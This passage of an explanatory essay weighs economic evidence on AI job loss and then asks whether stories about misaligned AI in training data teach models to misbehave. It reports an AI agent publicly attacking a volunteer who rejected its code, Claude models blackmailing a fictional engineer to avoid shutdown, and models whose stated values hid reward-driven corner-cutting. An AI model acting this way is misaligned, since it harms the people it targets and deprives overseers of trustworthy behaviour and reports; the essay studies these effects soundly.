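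Flight mainly objects that when AI makes production cheaper, prices also fall, so people can buy more. The owners of AI also spend their profits, invest them or pay them in tax. For the economy to collapse as in the memo, wages would have to collapse while those owners spent almost nothing. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week by the twenty-first century. Productivity soared as he predicted, but people found new things to want and went on working.

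The figures from early 2026 are weak evidence against a story about 2028. The argument about profits is much stronger and is a serious problem for "Ghost GDP". It shows that the money has to go somewhere, but not that it goes to workers. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause" in Britain's industrial revolution, when output per person grew for decades but wages stagnated. A similar pause could make life miserable for many people without crashing the stock market.

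In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Flight (2026) saw early signs by late April that investors were moving away from expecting AI to displace workers. They had started to worry more about shortages of computing power.

### Jobs in early 2026

Nobody can check the memo's main forecasts until 2028. Unemployment would have to rise by about 0.2 percentage points a month to get from 4.28% in February 2026 to 10.2% in June 2028. But the memo also describes software and consulting jobs as already collapsing, and Lichtenberg contrasts this with the growing number of job advertisements for software engineers. Job advertisements are a useful early sign because a company that wants fewer people will usually stop hiring before it starts firing, but these cover only one of the professions in the memo.

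AI was also spreading through workplaces at a pace closer to Flight's account than to the memo's. Flight describes daily use of generative AI at work as "unexpectedly stable", based on survey figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

Other figures fit the memo better. In February, analysts at the Bank of America Institute wrote that recent gains in productivity had been turning into company profits, while workers' income fell as a share of the American economy. But the economist Robert Allen, who named the Engels' pause, thinks the United States and Britain have been in another one since the early 1970s, long before AI could have been the cause. A falling share for workers is therefore weak evidence that the memo's spiral has begun.

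### Could the stories teach AI to misbehave?

Language models first learn to predict text, some of which is about AI. In much of the fiction about AI, a machine resists when an engineer tries to shut it down. The later training that makes a model a helpful assistant consists mostly of ordinary conversations and tasks.

Suppose a company has such a model handle its email, and one message says that another system will replace the model on Friday. The further training didn't cover this situation, but it resembles the opening of a film, and the model may continue the way the film would. If it does, people who wrote about dangerous AI to warn against it will have contributed to the model's behavior.

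*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* calls it a "dark irony" that worrying about AI becoming evil could make it so. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the problem, still called it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

When an AI model behaves like a machine in a story, that doesn't prove the story caused the behavior. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a volunteer rejected an AI agent's contribution to a software project. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. It could have learned this from a story about a vengeful machine, but it could also have learned it from the many angry posts online by people whose work was rejected.

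Researchers have to change the training text and compare the results to find the cause. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four small models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, another from text with nearly everything about AI removed, and the last two from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. These documents, which included news articles, research papers and science fiction, showed AI systems facing a tempting opportunity and either taking it or declining.

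The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. One scenario comes from *AI 2027*, where a system called Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The model has to choose between doing that and building the successor its developers asked for. The synthetic documents covered the situations in one set of scenarios but not those in a second set, which the researchers drew from a textbook.

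| Training text | Bad choices, situations the documents covered | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Almost no text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI evidently affects models like these, but the extra bad examples did little harm, and none in situations they didn't cover. Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. After all four models had the same assistant training, the one with good examples still did best, at 9% compared with 34% for the ordinary model when both were told to be helpful, harmless and honest. Even the model with extra bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest it may be easier to train away bad behaviour that a model has learned to recognise.

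The filter in the second row of the table removed almost all discussion of AI, good and bad, so the result doesn't show what would happen if only the frightening stories disappeared. The models were also tiny by current standards and could do little more than pick an answer.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test of the same documents on a much more capable model, similar to o4-mini. It compares a version trained on the good examples, one trained on the bad examples and one trained on neither. On Tice's own questions, the three ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in Tice's study. In realistic conversations, the versions trained on good and bad examples behaved about equally well, and on agent tasks all three did. In a few tests, the version trained on bad examples behaved better. OpenAI left out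 safety training because it could have hidden an effect, which makes the similar results more reassuring. The experiment still covers only one model and one kind of document.

### Characters who resemble the assistant

*Story Imprinting* (2026) found a stronger effect with stories that contain no AI at all. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. After training, the model responded this way in 16% of conversations where a user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. Without this training, GPT-4.1 did so in 0.3% of conversations with insults.

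In another experiment, the model became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks after training on stories in which a character's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets. The character never mentioned the dislike and gave good advice about spreadsheets.

Models picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled them. If the helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, and the dismissive ones talked about crows, the assistant mostly learned to talk about bees.

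This could matter for catastrophe scripts in particular, because Friendlyface, unlike the Terminator, has almost everything in common with a polite assistant until it starts to ruin people's lives. If the same effect occurs when a model learns from the whole internet, stories about useful products that go wrong could influence it more than stories about killer robots, but that is speculation for now. A hundred stories had this effect because the researchers used them in a short, concentrated round of training at the end, whereas a story on somebody's blog would be mixed in with everything else.

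### Stories about AI that behaves well

Anthropic has used fiction to improve its models. In earlier tests, Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the model relied on what it had learned about AI from its original training text, most likely from science fiction. Claude also behaved worse when the AI character in the test had a different name, which fits this explanation. But the researchers didn't train a model without science fiction, so the source is still a guess.

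Researchers generated stories in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. The stories explain why the AI acts as it does, and in many of them the most dramatic event is a difficult conversation. None was written to be about blackmail, but training on them together with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training.

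The stories were less efficient than a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas. Those conversations nearly eliminated bad behaviour across three similar tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

The effect of such documents can also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a fair-minded charter, even when another ship is cheaper. They then gave the models 8,192 practice examples in which the charter and the cheapest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples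 (2%) changed to favour the cheapest ship, the figure dropped to 13%.

The second model's stated preference was still to follow rules rather than make a profit, so anyone who checked it by asking about its values would have been satisfied, as MegaAI's testers were with Friendlyface. Baines and colleagues warn that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies. Even so, a company that trains a model on admirable stories and then accidentally rewards it for cutting corners shouldn't count on the stories to outweigh the reward.

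### Fewer stories, or better training data?

AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has considered whether to stop writing such stories. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training shapes a model much more than the stories in its initial training text do, and that anything the group writes is "a drop in the ocean". If stories about bad AI do turn out to make models misbehave, it says, companies can clean their data or add a million stories about good AI. It also argues that if a superintelligence's behaviour depends on details like these when somebody switches it on, its makers have already failed.

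A reader objected that a model might still fall back on characters from the text it was first trained on in situations that later training hadn't covered. Anthropic later came to the same view of why Claude resorted to blackmail, so the first argument is weaker than it seemed.

The second argument, that a single story barely affects AI models, is very strong. Tice and colleagues had to add about 5.5 billion tokens, or fragments of words, to raise the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51%. A 2,000-word story is around 2,700 tokens, so that is equivalent to about two million stories. A famous scenario adds more text than its own length, because people quote it and argue about it, but even a thousand copies would have hardly any effect. Holding back a new story would also leave the old ones in place. A writer who gives up a story out of concern for AI models therefore loses whatever it might have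 done for human readers and gets almost nothing in return.

Developers, by contrast, can change billions of words at once. Filtering is a reasonable precaution for some texts, such as detailed explanations of how companies monitor their models. But it seems a worse general remedy than adding good examples, which had a larger effect in Tice's experiment and didn't require anyone to find and delete a tenth of the data. A model that has never read about AI misbehaviour may also be less useful to people trying to prevent it.

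The AI systems in Slopworld and Artificial Escalation have no goals of their own, so a model could hardly learn scheming from them. Turry and Friendlyface are more likely to be bad influences. For authors who worry about this, a better option than silence is to show an AI that considers the harmful action and explains why it won't take it, as many of Tice's good examples do. The calendar assistant story, for instance, could have a second version in which the assistant notices that it keeps postponing every argument, tells the port officials, and restores their meeting to Monday morning.
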